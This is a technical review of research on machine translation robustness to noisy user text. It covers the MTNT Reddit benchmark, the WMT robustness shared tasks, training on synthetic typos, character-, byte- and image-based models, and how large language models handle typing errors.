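Dividing by n stops long lines from scoring low just because they are long. Michel and Neubig scored every clean sentence the same way and set the limit at the score that only 1 per cent of them fall below. A comment counts as noisy if any of its lines scores below this limit, so longer comments have more chances to qualify. If each line of an ordinary comment independently had a 1 per cent chance of falling below the limit, a ten-line comment would qualify 9.6 per cent of the time.

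For these comparisons, a program converted the text to lower case and stripped Reddit's formatting codes. The published comments keep their original form.

### Translation and size

An outside company supplied the translations, working from whole comments with the title of the discussion attached. The quality varied, probably because slang and jokes are hard even for professionals. Michel and Neubig therefore split the test comments into sentences by hand and removed poor translations. They checked the training data less closely and used a program to split it. The numbers of sentence pairs were:

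| Direction | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 36,058 | 852 | 1,020 |
| French to English | 19,161 | 886 | 1,022 |
| English to Japanese | 5,775 | 852 | 1,002 |
| Japanese to English | 6,506 | 965 | 1,020 |

They also released the comments left untranslated, about 85,000 in English, 29,000 in French and 35,000 in Japanese.

Helcl, Libovický and Popel (2019), in *CUNI System for the WMT19 Robustness Task*, noticed that the training and validation data seem to come from one alphabetical list. All the validation sentences start with "Y" or a later letter, so the training data has no sentences that begin with "You", a common opening in online discussion. This flaw does not affect the test data, and Michel and Neubig did not use the validation data in their own experiments.

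It is also unclear what the translators were told to do with the noise. Helcl and colleagues say the translators were asked to preserve it, but Nishimwe and colleagues left MTNT out of their comparison of datasets because it came with no details of any instructions. The translations do contain noise, such as "REEEEEE bored of the normies on my eiffel". In *Ask Language Model to Clean Your Noisy Translation Data*, Bolding, Liao and colleagues (2023) counted 1.7 spelling and grammar errors per 100 words in the English translations, compared with 0.4 in a news test set. They used GPT-3.5 to produce a version of MTNT with cleaner translations.

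### How many errors real comments contain

Michel and Neubig ran the source side of their test sets through spelling and grammar checkers, using Grammarly for English and Microsoft Word for French and Japanese. They counted emojis and profanities with word lists and search patterns. These are the numbers per 100 words:

| Source text | Spelling | Grammar | Emojis | Profanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
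| English news | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.03 |
| English comments on news sites | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| English MTNT | 2.18 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| French news | 2.78 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 |
| French comments on news sites | 1.69 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| French MTNT | 4.60 | 1.46 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Japanese subtitles | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Japanese MTNT | 0.27 | 1.53 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The French spelling figures are too high because Word seems to count names as errors. But the difference between MTNT and news is similar in both languages, with MTNT having 1.8 more errors per 100 words in French and 2.0 more in English.

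The English text in MTNT has ten times as many spelling errors as news, but still only one per 46 words, or roughly one every three sentences. Belinkov and Bisk had replaced between 40 and 51 per cent of the words in their test sets with misspellings, about twenty times the rate in MTNT. Ordinary Reddit comments probably contain fewer errors than MTNT, since its selection favoured comments with unknown words. Some of the errors Grammarly counted may also have been slang or jargon.

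Other kinds of noise are too rare in the test data for an average score to reflect them. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux, 2019) reports 5 emojis and 36 unusually capitalised words in the MTNT test data. Michel and Neubig's rates imply more than 40 emojis in each of the English–French test sets, perhaps because they used a broader definition. By either count, a system could get every emoji wrong and lose very little BLEU.

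### The first scores

Michel and Neubig wanted to see how a standard system would cope, so they trained small recurrent networks that read subwords. The training data was 2.2 million sentence pairs for English and French, from the European Parliament and news commentary, and 3.9 million for English and Japanese. They then fine-tuned each system with a single pass through the MTNT training data. The BLEU scores were:

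| Direction | Other test sets | MTNT | MTNT after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 33.52 (news), 33.03 (comments on news sites) | 21.77 | 29.73 |
| French to English | 28.93 (news), 30.76 (comments on news sites) | 23.27 | 30.29 |
| English to Japanese | 14.51 (TED talks), 20.82 (Kyoto articles), 15.77 (subtitles) | 9.02 | 12.45 |
| Japanese to English | 13.25 (TED talks), 20.77 (Kyoto articles), 18.00 (subtitles) | 6.65 | 9.82 |

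Misspellings can explain only a small part of the 12-point gap between news and MTNT in English to French. The formula that fitted Belinkov and Bisk's results, BLEU(0) × (1 − d)^2.5, predicts a fall from 33.5 to 31.7 when 2.18 per cent of words are misspelled. *Training on Synthetic Noise* measured similar losses by adding real misspellings to TED talks. The score fell from 34.2 to 32.7 with errors in 2.4 per cent of the German words, and from 39.6 to 37.3 with errors in 3.3 per cent of the French words.

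The same study also used MTNT to test a system trained on random letter errors. Compared with an ordinary system, it scored half a point lower from English to French (20.6 against 21.1) and half a point higher from French to English (24.1 against 23.6). The training had clearly helped with misspelled TED talks, so most of MTNT's difficulty must come from something other than letter errors.

### What the systems got wrong

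Three French comments that Michel and Neubig published give a better idea of the difficulty. These are the parts that caused the most trouble:

| Source | Human translation | System | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque* | I miss sulking in the underground | I do not know what is going on in the metro | I do not want to be in the metro |
| *je passais à côté d'un truc vu les upvotes* | I was missing something considering the upvotes | I was passing over a nucleus in view of the Yupvoots | I was going next to a nucleus in view of the upvotes |
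| *noël / pâques* | Christmas / Easter | a pale/poward | no…l / pesc…e |

The first comment contains no misspellings. The system failed on a colloquial expression, *faire la gueule*, and on a sentence structure that is rare in parliamentary speeches. Its translation is fluent, so an English reader would have no reason to suspect that the comment was about missing a bad mood.

In the second comment, *upvotes* was probably not in the system's training data, so the system assembled a new word from pieces. Fine-tuning corrected that word, which is common on Reddit, but the system still translated *truc* ("thing") as "nucleus". The holiday names in the third comment are ordinary words written without capitals, and even after fine-tuning, the system still left out parts of them.

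Michel and Neubig compared how often short word sequences occurred in the systems' output and in the human translations across the whole test set. The systems' output was more formal. In English, "I do not" and "it is not" appeared too often, and "I don't" and "it's" too rarely. In French, *votre* ("your", formal or plural) appeared too often, and *tu* ("you", informal) and *ça* ("that") too rarely. In Japanese, *ore*, an informal word for "I", appeared too rarely.

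Formal wording can lower BLEU a lot without changing the meaning. Suppose the reference is "I don't know why he said that" and the system writes "I do not know why he said that". If *don't* counts as one word, p₁ to p₄ are 6/8, 4/7, 3/6 and 2/5, and the score is 54 out of 100. Some of the gap in BLEU between news and MTNT therefore reflects a difference in tone, and some of the improvement from fine-tuning may come from learning informal wording such as "don't".

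From Japanese to English, the output was often incoherent, with repeated strings such as "no, no, no" and "so on and so on".

### Separating noise from topic and style

Some errors remained after fine-tuning, and Michel and Neubig concluded that noisy text is more than a problem of adaptation. But *faire la gueule* and *upvotes* are difficult because they are informal or specific to Reddit, and a larger training set with more informal text might have fixed such errors. In a 2021 thesis, Michel presented MTNT as a test of distributional shift, meaning any difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. That description fits the benchmark better because it includes differences in topic and style as well as noise.

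MTNT cannot be used to separate these causes because it has no cleaned versions of the source comments. Belinkov and Bisk could translate the same talk with and without errors and attribute the difference to the errors. With MTNT, researchers can only compare Reddit comments to other sentences about other subjects. Peters and Martins make a similar point about social media text in general, where nobody has labelled the errors. The cleaned version by Bolding and colleagues does not solve the problem because it changes only the translations.

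Scores on different test sets are also hard to compare. Half of the sentences in the news test set were translated from the other language, and translated text tends to be plainer than original writing. Punctuation can affect scores too. In a 2019 competition that used new Reddit comments, collected in the same way, Bérard and colleagues gained 5 BLEU points from English to French by matching their quotation marks to the style of the references.

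The gap also depends on the system. Before any training on MTNT, the larger transformer built by Bérard and colleagues scored 39.1 on MTNT and 39.3 on news from French to English, but 33.1 on MTNT and 40.7 on news from English to French. Differences between the test sets probably account for part of this contrast, so it is weak evidence that noise matters much more in English than in French. Li, Michel and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*, suggested that future competitions control the kind of noise and separate the sources of improvement.

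Fujii, Mita and colleagues (2020), in *PheMT*, did this for part of the Japanese data. They took MTNT comments with good translations and asked crowd workers to find certain non-standard expressions and rewrite them in standard form. The rest of each sentence stayed the same. They then translated both versions and recorded the BLEU score and how often the system translated the expression itself correctly. The table shows their results for a transformer trained on 14 million sentence pairs, and for Google Translate in June 2020:

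| Expression | Transformer, BLEU | Transformer, expression correct | Google, expression correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations | 14.5 → 14.4 | 33.6% → 33.0% | 41.1% → 36.8% |
| Colloquial spellings | 13.8 → 14.9 | 14.5% → 24.4% | 19.2% → 26.2% |
| Words in an unusual script | 13.7 → 15.3 | 13.6% → 38.8% | 23.3% → 37.9% |

Unusual scripts caused the most harm. Japanese writers can spell out a word phonetically instead of using its normal characters, and one commenter did this with *gyakutai* ("abuse"). The ending *-tai* often means "want to", and the transformer translated "It's abuse!" as "I want to do it!" It translated the sentence correctly when the word was written in its usual characters. Standardising abbreviations did not help overall, partly because this expanded familiar acronyms such as WHO into long phrases.

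The samples are small. For unusual scripts, the transformer improved from 14 correct expressions out of 103 to 40. Still, the topic and style are otherwise the same within each pair, so the comparison shows that non-standard forms cause errors. It also shows that these errors have little effect on BLEU, and that the comments remained hard to translate after the repair, with scores of about 15. However, Fujii and colleagues changed only the targeted expression, so other noise may have remained. For English, *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025* (Bawden and Sagot, 2025) describes a set of Reddit comments with manually normalised versions.

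A correctly spelled comment about a new video game could pass MTNT's unknown-word test because of the game's name, while one whose only mistake was *could of* would fail it. Fujii and colleagues found names in more than 40 per cent of a sample of 500 sentences from the Japanese data. The language model is then used to favour comments that would be improbable in news, parliamentary debates and similar text. This made sense in 2018, when translation systems were trained on the same kind of text. But *upvote* is common in web text, so a comment that was unusual in 2018 may be easy for a later system trained on large amounts of it.

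## Training systems to withstand noise, and the shared tasks that tested them (2019–2022)

Belinkov and Bisk had found that training on synthetic errors barely helped a system handle human misspellings. In 2019 Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues reported that such training did help, in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. The results differ mostly because the two teams chose different errors.

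Karpukhin and colleagues trained transformers on TED talks. Like charCNN, these networks compute each source word's vector from its letters. During training, a program left each word unchanged with a probability of 60 per cent, and made each of these edits with a probability of 10 per cent:

- delete a letter (*whale* becomes *whle*)
- insert a letter (*wxhale*)
- replace a letter (*whalz*)
- swap two neighbouring letters (*wahle*)

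The program drew new errors on every pass through the training text. The test errors were human misspellings, as in Belinkov and Bisk's tests, and the training never used them. These are the BLEU scores:

| Source | Words misspelled | Trained on clean text | Trained with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |
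| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 |
| French | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 |
| French | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 |

At the highest error rates, the training recovered between a fifth and a half of the lost points. Scores on clean text changed by less than a point.

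Karpukhin and colleagues trained German systems on one kind of error at a time, and on all the kinds except one, to find out which mattered. On the test text with the most misspellings, the system trained on text without errors scored 12.49, and the system trained on all four kinds scored 23.34.

| Edit | Only this edit | All edits except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insert | 15.00 | 18.81 |
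| Replace | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletions helped most, followed by insertions. Belinkov and Bisk had used neither, and the swaps and replacements they did use also did little on their own here, so the two studies largely agree about the errors both tested. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions change the distances between the remaining letters, which forces the network's filters to tolerate shifts. The first column somewhat understates the effect of each edit, because those systems were trained with errors in only 10 per cent of words, compared with 40 per cent for the full mixture.

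The same training made no clear difference on MTNT. This is consistent with the large gains on TED talks, which appeared only when misspellings were frequent. At rates similar to MTNT's (1.6 to 3.3 per cent of words), the training changed the TED score by −0.1 to +1.2 points. Even if every misspelling in MTNT's Reddit comments were an ordinary typo, the benefit would barely raise the BLEU score.

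### Imitating online comments

In *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019) tried to imitate more of what people do in comments. They took a small French–English system trained on European Parliament debates and trained it further on 100,000 altered sentences from the same debates.

One method used rules to add noise. Each word had a 4 per cent chance of gaining or losing a letter, and the program could also insert a stray function word (1.5 per cent), a swear word (0.7 per cent) or an emoticon (0.2 per cent). The other method produced imperfect French by translating French sentences into English and back, using two systems trained on TED talks and MTNT. One version used a label to steer their output towards the style of MTNT.

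| Further training | BLEU on MTNT | BLEU after fine-tuning on MTNT as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.42 | 23.74 |
| Errors made by rules | 13.53 | 25.05 |
| Round trip, no label | 18.71 | 24.84 |
| Round trip with MTNT label | 20.49 | 25.75 |

The rules alone lowered the score. Vaibhav and colleagues found that swear words did the most harm on clean text, and suspected that inserting them at random doesn't reflect how people swear.

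The labelled round trip gained 6 points without direct fine-tuning on MTNT. But the systems that produced the altered sentences had trained on MTNT, so those sentences could carry Reddit's vocabulary and style. Real comments helped more than imitations. Fine-tuning on about 18,000 MTNT pairs added 9.3 points, and the best imitation added only 2.0 more.

### The first shared task

A shared task is a competition in which every team translates the same test set. WMT held its first shared task on robustness in 2019 and received 23 submissions from 11 teams. The organisers, Li and colleagues, collected new Reddit comments by the same procedure as for MTNT and kept the reference translations hidden. Each of the four translation directions had between 1,111 and 1,401 test items.

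Almost all entries used only the permitted training data, which included MTNT. Teams could draw on 40.9 million other sentence pairs for French and English, but only 3.9 million for Japanese and English. Professional translators rated the output from 1 to 100 while looking at the source and the reference. The table gives BLEU first and the human rating second, for teams that described their systems:

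| System | English–French | French–English | English–Japanese | Japanese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 22.1 | 25.6 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Naver Labs Europe | 41.4 / 75.5 | 47.9 / 85.3 | 17.7 / 63.9 | 16.4 / 74.1 |
| Charles University | 38.5 / 66.3 | 44.8 / 82.0 | – | – |
| Baidu and Oregon State | 36.4 / 71.5 | 43.6 / 80.6 | – | – |
| Johns Hopkins | – | 40.2 / 76.3 | 14.7 / 58.5 | 12.0 / 65.4 |
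| NTT | – | – | 16.9 / 66.5 | 14.8 / 71.3 |
| Carnegie Mellon | – | 32.3 / 58.2 | – | – |
| NICT | – | – | 11.1 / 44.7 | 7.6 / 49.1 |
| FOKUS | 24.2 / 52.5 | 29.9 / 62.6 | – | 6.4 / 48.5 |

Naver Labs Europe had the highest BLEU score in every translation direction and the highest human rating in every direction except English to Japanese. For English to Japanese, the translators who rated the output preferred NTT's, which Li and colleagues found slightly more colloquial, though still too formal for Reddit.

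BLEU and the human ratings agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.94 in each translation direction. High correlations are easier to reach when systems differ so much in quality. BLEU was less reliable between similar systems. From English to French, Charles University scored 2 BLEU points higher than Baidu and Oregon State, but the translators rated it 5 points lower.

### Naver Labs Europe's system

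Bérard and colleagues spent much of their effort on cleaning the training data. Their first French–English system left 126 of MTNT's 1,022 test sentences in French and hallucinated on 46 others. It translated *T'as trouvé un champion on dirait!* ("You got yourself a champion it seems!") as "I've never seen videos that SEXY !!!". The recurring phrases in these hallucinations came from CommonCrawl, a collection of automatically gathered web sentence pairs, many of them mismatched.

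Bérard and colleagues built three filters. The first removed sentence pairs in which either side was in the wrong language, and the second removed pairs in which one side was much longer than the other. The third used attention weights to find mismatched pairs. When the system hallucinated, almost all its attention went to the marker at the end of the source sentence rather than to the words, and the same pattern appeared when they made a trained system reproduce the given translation of a mismatched pair.

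| Filters | Output left in French | Hallucinations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126 | 46 | 34.4 |
| Language | 0 | 29 | 37.7 |
| Language and length | 0 | 10 | 39.6 |
| Language, length and attention | 0 | 0 | 38.7 |

They chose the last version, giving up 0.9 BLEU points to remove the remaining hallucinations. Dropping CommonCrawl would also have removed them, but the BLEU score would have been only 35.2. CommonCrawl supplied just 8 per cent of the sentence pairs, but it was evidently closer to Reddit than most of the other data.

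The team enlarged the training set by back-translation, which uses text that exists only in the target language. To train a French–English system, they machine-translated English comments from Reddit and news sites into French and used the results as source sentences. The system is still trained to produce English that people wrote, even though the French may contain errors.

Labels at the start of each source sentence distinguished these materials. One label named the collection, such as MTNT or the European Parliament, and another said whether the source was genuine, machine-translated or artificially noisy. The test set always received the label for genuine text. Labelling the collections worked about as well as fine-tuning on MTNT, and it worked better on other kinds of text.

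Three further techniques dealt with noise directly:

- *Capitals.* To a subword system, *TASTY* and *tasty* are unrelated strings. The team put all text in lower case and added a marker after each subword that had been capitalised, so that the system could use the same vector for both.
- *Emojis and names.* A placeholder replaced every emoji, user name and community name. The system copied the placeholder, and a program then put the original back.
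- *Misspellings.* A program replaced words in part of the training data with variants found on Reddit, and applied rules for common errors such as *your* for *you're* or French *sa* for *ça*.

### More data or better handling of noise

Bérard and colleagues published the score after each step on the new Reddit comments:

| Step | French–English | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 25.6 | 22.1 |
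| Large transformer | 40.9 | 37.0 |
| Adding MTNT and labels | 45.0 | 39.0 |
| Adding back-translation and artificial errors | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Combining four models | 47.9 | 41.4 |

About 70 per cent of the improvement from French to English, and 77 per cent from English to French, came before the system had trained on MTNT. This earlier improvement came from a larger network and far more data than the baseline's 2.2 million pairs. Artificial errors can account for at most part of the 2-point gain in the fourth row, because that row also includes back-translation. Bérard and colleagues write that their techniques for capitals, emojis and misspellings had little or no effect on BLEU.

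Other entries also benefited from more training data or a larger model. Carnegie Mellon built a system that rewrote the noisy source in clean form before translating it, but the team attributed its gains to the additional training data it had created. Johns Hopkins gained 5.8 points by adding filtered general text. Charles University's large transformer beat the baseline by more than 10 points before fine-tuning on MTNT. Fine-tuning then added about 2 points, compared with about 8 for the baseline, so a good part of the baseline's gain probably came from learning ordinary language that the larger model had already learned.

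Handling noise brought some measurable gains. NTT's placeholders for emojis and emoticons added 1.4 points from Japanese to English and 0.7 in the other direction. Li and colleagues found that Naver's system was clearly better at words in capitals, which are too rare to affect BLEU much. Naver's system correctly kept "THAT GOES EVERYWHERE" in a comment where the Charles University system struggled.

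### The 2020 task and catastrophic errors

The second shared task moved away from misspellings. Michel, who helped organise both tasks, describes its focus as general robustness to unfamiliar domains. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports 59 submissions from 11 teams. In a "zero-shot" phase, teams had the training data from that year's news competition but no information about the test text. In a "few-shot" phase, they received around 10,000 sentence pairs from one of the test domains.

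The test sets were Wikipedia editors' comments, Reddit comments, and sentences from Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech. To make the Wikipedia set difficult, the organisers oversampled toxic comments and ran all the comments through their own translation system. They then favoured comments that contained idioms or whose translations introduced toxic words, lost names or emojis, or reversed the sentiment. This probably made the set hardest for systems similar to theirs.

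Three translators rated each of 400 translations per system and test set, on a scale from 1 to 5. If they gave a rating below 3, they also recorded whether the translation contained a catastrophic error, meaning one that could mislead the reader in a serious way. Examples include an added insult, a wrong name, a lost negation or a wrong number. The ranges below cover the systems that the translators rated:

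| Test set | Direction | Systems' translations with a catastrophic error | Human references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | English–German | 49–76% | 23% |
| Wikipedia | English–Japanese | 51–70% | 23% |
| Reddit | Japanese–English | 45–51% | 18% |
| Reddit | English–Japanese | 36–49% | 16% |
| Common Voice | German–English | 6–15% | 4% |

Raters found catastrophic errors in professional translations of nearly a quarter of the Wikipedia comments, a rate that is hard to believe. Specia and colleagues suspect that raters misread the guidelines, for instance by marking toxic translations of toxic comments as errors. The most common category was also an undefined "other", which included untranslated text. The absolute rates are therefore too high, though machines did clearly worse than people on the same scale.

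BLEU correlated much less strongly with human ratings than in 2019, with correlations as low as 0.52 for English–Japanese Reddit comments. On Japanese–English Reddit comments, a commercial online system tied for the highest BLEU score but got the lowest human rating of the five systems compared.

Only Naver and the French laboratory LIMSI worked specifically on robustness. LIMSI trained a small add-on layer on artificially noisy text, but a layer trained on web text worked better. Naver found that artificial errors helped with noisy input but not with new domains. The Chinese company OPPO made no special effort on robustness, but it got the best human ratings among the zero-shot systems on Reddit comments in both translation directions.

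Training on a few thousand examples from MTNT helped more. It reduced the share of Reddit comments in which Naver's English–Japanese system made catastrophic errors from 49 to 36 per cent. The share for Wikipedia comments also fell, from 59 to 51 per cent, although the MTNT examples came from Reddit.

### Reading letters, bytes or pictures

Another way to deal with misspellings is to stop using subwords. Libovický, Schmid and Fraser (2021), in *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?*, tested this with more than 100 million training pairs per language, about half of them from back-translation. They used chrF (here from 0 to 1) and a program that added typos to news text:

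| Direction | System reads | Clean news | News with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | Subwords | 0.585 | 0.436 |
| English–Czech | Letters | 0.568 | 0.497 |
| English–German | Subwords | 0.603 | 0.464 |
| English–German | Letters | 0.588 | 0.515 |

Translating character by character instead of in subwords roughly halved the damage from noise. It did not generally help with medical or computing texts, and it slightly lowered quality on clean news. Libovický and Fraser had earlier found character-level systems to be about five times slower than subword systems. Of 145 WMT system descriptions from 2018 to 2020, including those for the robustness tasks, only two described character-level systems.

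Real user comments are a harder test for translation systems than typos. *Noisy UGC Translation at the Character Level* (2021) showed that standard character-based systems did worse than subword systems on user-generated text. The character-based systems were very sensitive to rare and unknown characters, and changing the number of characters in their vocabulary made them much more robust.

Representing text as bytes avoids unknown characters, because computers store every letter and emoji as a sequence of bytes, and each byte has only 256 possible values. Wang, Cho and Gu (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation with Byte-Level Subwords*, merged frequent byte sequences into larger units and matched the performance of ordinary subwords with a vocabulary one-eighth the size. *ByT5* (2021) presented a language model that reads single bytes. On tasks other than translation, it lost less accuracy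 under synthetic noise than a similar subword model.

In *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, Salesky, Etter and Post (2021) built a system that translated from images of text. A program draws the sentence as a greyscale image and cuts it into overlapping vertical strips. A small image-processing network turns each strip into a vector, and an ordinary transformer translates from these vectors. A misspelled word still looks much like the correct one, and a Latin *a* looks the same as a Cyrillic *а*, although a computer stores them as different characters.

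On clean TED talks, the visual system's scores ranged from 1.3 points below the subword system's (Japanese) to 1.5 points above (German). On German text with heavily scrambled words, it scored 25.9, compared with 1.9 for the subword system. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin lookalikes, even every letter that had one, hardly affected the visual system, while the subword system's score fell towards zero. For one sentence with swapped letters, the visual system correctly produced "But you have to know two things about me first", while the subword system produced "But you've got to get into a little about you."

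The advantage nearly disappeared on real comments. On MTNT, the visual system scored 26.3 from French to English, compared with 26.4 for subwords and 26.7 for letters. From Japanese, the scores were 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7, all too low to be very useful. Salesky and colleagues had trained these systems on only about 200,000 sentences from TED talks, so the unfamiliar subject matter may have hidden some of the benefit. But image-based systems are best suited to scrambled letters and lookalikes, which make up little of MTNT. Reading text as an image also does not help a system translate an expression it has never learned, such as *faire la gueule*.

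### Variation without misspellings

Correctly written sentences can also cause translation errors. Bremerman, Ren and May (2022), in *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*, studied different wordings of a source sentence that should all have the same translation. The multilingual model M2M-100 correctly translated a Portuguese request with *por favor* as "Please don't wake her up now." It translated the same request with the rarer *por obséquio*, which also means "please", as "For obsession, don't wake her up now." The model mistranslated 52 of 92 wordings of one Japanese sentence about a kind of tomato.

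The wordings came from the language-learning company Duolingo, which had collected an average of 300 accepted translations for each English exercise. Bremerman and colleagues reversed the direction and translated all of them back into English. Besides BLEU, they measured consistency. If n wordings produce groups of identical translations with sizes g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, from largest to smallest, then

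consistency = (g₁/1 + g₂/2 + g₃/3 + …) / n

For 1,000 wordings that produce three translations, 750, 200 and 50 times, consistency is (750 + 100 + 16.7)/1,000, or 0.87. A system that always gave the same wrong answer would score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside BLEU. The table gives BLEU and then consistency, multiplied by 100:

| Fine-tuning of M2M-100 | Hungarian | Japanese | Portuguese |
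|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 / 55.8 | 44.6 / 52.4 | 49.5 / 54.7 |
| One common wording per sentence | 52.7 / 60.6 | 55.8 / 60.0 | 51.2 / 47.3 |
| The common wording and nine artificial variants | 51.3 / 60.1 | 55.5 / 60.3 | 52.8 / 51.4 |
| Ten human wordings | 65.9 / 75.7 | 65.2 / 73.8 | 67.3 / 72.3 |

The second row shows how much the model gains just from seeing Duolingo sentences. The artificial variants for Hungarian and Portuguese, which had random changes to letters and capitals, added almost nothing to that gain. For Japanese, a program made the variants using simple rules, such as replacing one word for "I" with another, and these did not help either. Ten human wordings raised BLEU by another 9 to 16 points.

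Some of this improvement carried over to languages not included in the fine-tuning. Training on Hungarian, Japanese and Portuguese together raised the Korean score from 45.5 to 68.5, although training on single wordings in another language had already raised it to 59.4.

The improvement did not carry over to Japanese Reddit comments from MTNT, where the fine-tuned models scored lower than the original M2M-100. They had been trained on short, correct sentences written for language learners, and may have lost some of their ability to handle other kinds of text.

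## Typos and large language models (2023–2026)

By 2023 translation was shifting to large multilingual models and chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the older remedies for noise were hard to apply to them. Training on noisy text takes more computation as a model grows, and a trained model that takes subwords as input cannot easily be switched to letters or pictures. In a study posted in 2024 and published at the ACL conference in July 2025, Peters and Martins asked whether the newer models needed these remedies at all.

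### Typing errors in up to every word

They took clean sentences from FLORES-200, a multilingual test set, and translated them between English and German, French, Korean and Portuguese. Before translation, a program put an error into a chosen share of the source words, from 10 to 100 per cent. It swapped two neighbouring letters (*nosie*), dropped a letter (*noie*), doubled a letter (*noiise*) or replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard (*noide*). The keyboard errors followed the usual layout for each language. Korean writing combines several letters into one block, so the program first split the blocks into single keystrokes.

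Peters and Martins compared four systems:

- OPUS is a collection of small transformers, each trained from scratch for one language pair. The ones in this test had between 74 and 235 million parameters.
- NLLB is a conventional translation model for 202 languages, here in a version with 3.3 billion parameters.
- Tower is a language model with 7 billion parameters, made by training Meta's Llama 2 further for translation between 10 languages.
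- GPT-3.5 is an OpenAI language model whose size and training data are secret.

To express a system's losses as one number, they fitted a straight line to its COMET scores. If p is the share of words with an error and d is the change in COMET compared with clean text, then the best line through zero has the slope

COMET-slope = Σ (p × d) / Σ p²

Suppose a system loses 20 points when a quarter of the words contain errors, 40 points when half do, and 50 points when all do. Its COMET-slope is −75/1.3125, or about −57. A slope closer to zero means a more robust system. These are some of the real results:

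| Direction | System | COMET on clean text | Swap | Drop | Double | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | OPUS | 84.61 | −73.61 | −69.40 | −56.35 | −74.13 |
| English–German | NLLB | 87.82 | −22.45 | −22.13 | −3.73 | −26.20 |
| English–German | Tower | 88.21 | −19.42 | −18.42 | −3.21 | −28.64 |
| English–German | GPT-3.5 | 88.52 | −3.89 | −6.59 | −1.14 | −8.19 |
| French–English | OPUS | 89.21 | −66.00 | −50.72 | −33.00 | −66.05 |
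| French–English | NLLB | 89.25 | −20.75 | −17.10 | −5.36 | −21.80 |
| French–English | Tower | 89.63 | −27.64 | −17.93 | −4.39 | −31.89 |
| French–English | GPT-3.5 | 89.45 | −5.85 | −5.68 | −1.42 | −8.63 |

The slope is the estimated number of points a system would lose if every word contained an error. For swaps in English-to-German translation, that is 73.61 points for OPUS and 3.89 for GPT-3.5. A swap in one word out of ten would lower their scores by about 7.4 and 0.4 points. With a swap in every word, GPT-3.5 would score an estimated 84.6, the same as OPUS scored on clean text.

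The estimated loss of 73.61 points for OPUS should not be taken literally, because it would leave the system with a score of 11, below the 33.5 that Zouhar and colleagues got for empty output. The losses probably level off once the translation is useless, as in the invented example, where the slope is −57 but the system never lost more than 50 points. If so, OPUS loses more at low error rates than the slope implies.

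Scores on clean text barely predicted these differences. OPUS was within 3 COMET points of the best system in every direction except English to German, where it was 3.9 points behind. From French to English, OPUS and GPT-3.5 were 0.24 points apart, less than the half-point that Nishimwe and colleagues treat as meaningful, yet swaps lowered OPUS's score eleven times as much as GPT-3.5's.

GPT-3.5 was much less impressive on Korean. Its slope for swaps in Korean-to-English translation was −20.89, close to NLLB's −22.89, and doubled letters harmed it slightly more than they harmed NLLB.

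The newer systems' errors may also be harder to notice. Peters and Martins used a small language model to measure how natural the English output was. In French-to-English translation, the output of NLLB and GPT-3.5 stayed fluent as the number of swaps increased, even though it became less accurate.

### The search for a cause

None of the three openly available systems used a technique designed to improve robustness. OPUS was at least 14 times smaller than the others and the only one limited to single language pairs, so size and multilingual training were the obvious explanations for the difference in robustness.

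Peters and Martins tested both by adding three models to the English-to-French experiment with swaps. A 1.2-billion-parameter version of M2M, the older multilingual family that Guerreiro and colleagues had tested for hallucinations, degraded nearly as much as OPUS. Many languages and a billion parameters are therefore not enough to make a system robust. NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters held up about as well as the version with 3.3 billion. Size may still matter within a family, since an NLLB model with 600 million parameters did better than M2M and OPUS but worse than the larger NLLB models. However, that model had learned partly by imitating a much larger one, so it differed in more than size.

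Multilingual training may help spread robustness from one translation direction to others. *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* (2023) trained multilingual systems on noisy text in one direction and found that they also improved on noisy text in other directions. Robustness to altered words transferred more readily than robustness to altered letters, so this transfer is a weaker explanation for resistance to typos.

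Another possible explanation is the design of language models, which treat the source as the beginning of a text to continue. *Language Models are Good Translators* (2021) compared such a model with a standard transformer on source sentences with missing words. The language model did better, and its lead generally grew as more words were removed. But missing words are a different problem from misspelled ones, and this design cannot explain the contrast between NLLB and M2M, because both have a separate encoder.

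Peters and Martins also looked at how the systems cut up words. Even dropped letters, which make words shorter, led to more pieces. The table shows the average number of pieces per word on clean text and on text with neighbouring-key errors:

| Source language | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.25 → 2.71 | 1.40 → 2.20 | 1.42 → 2.47 | 1.24 → 2.23 |
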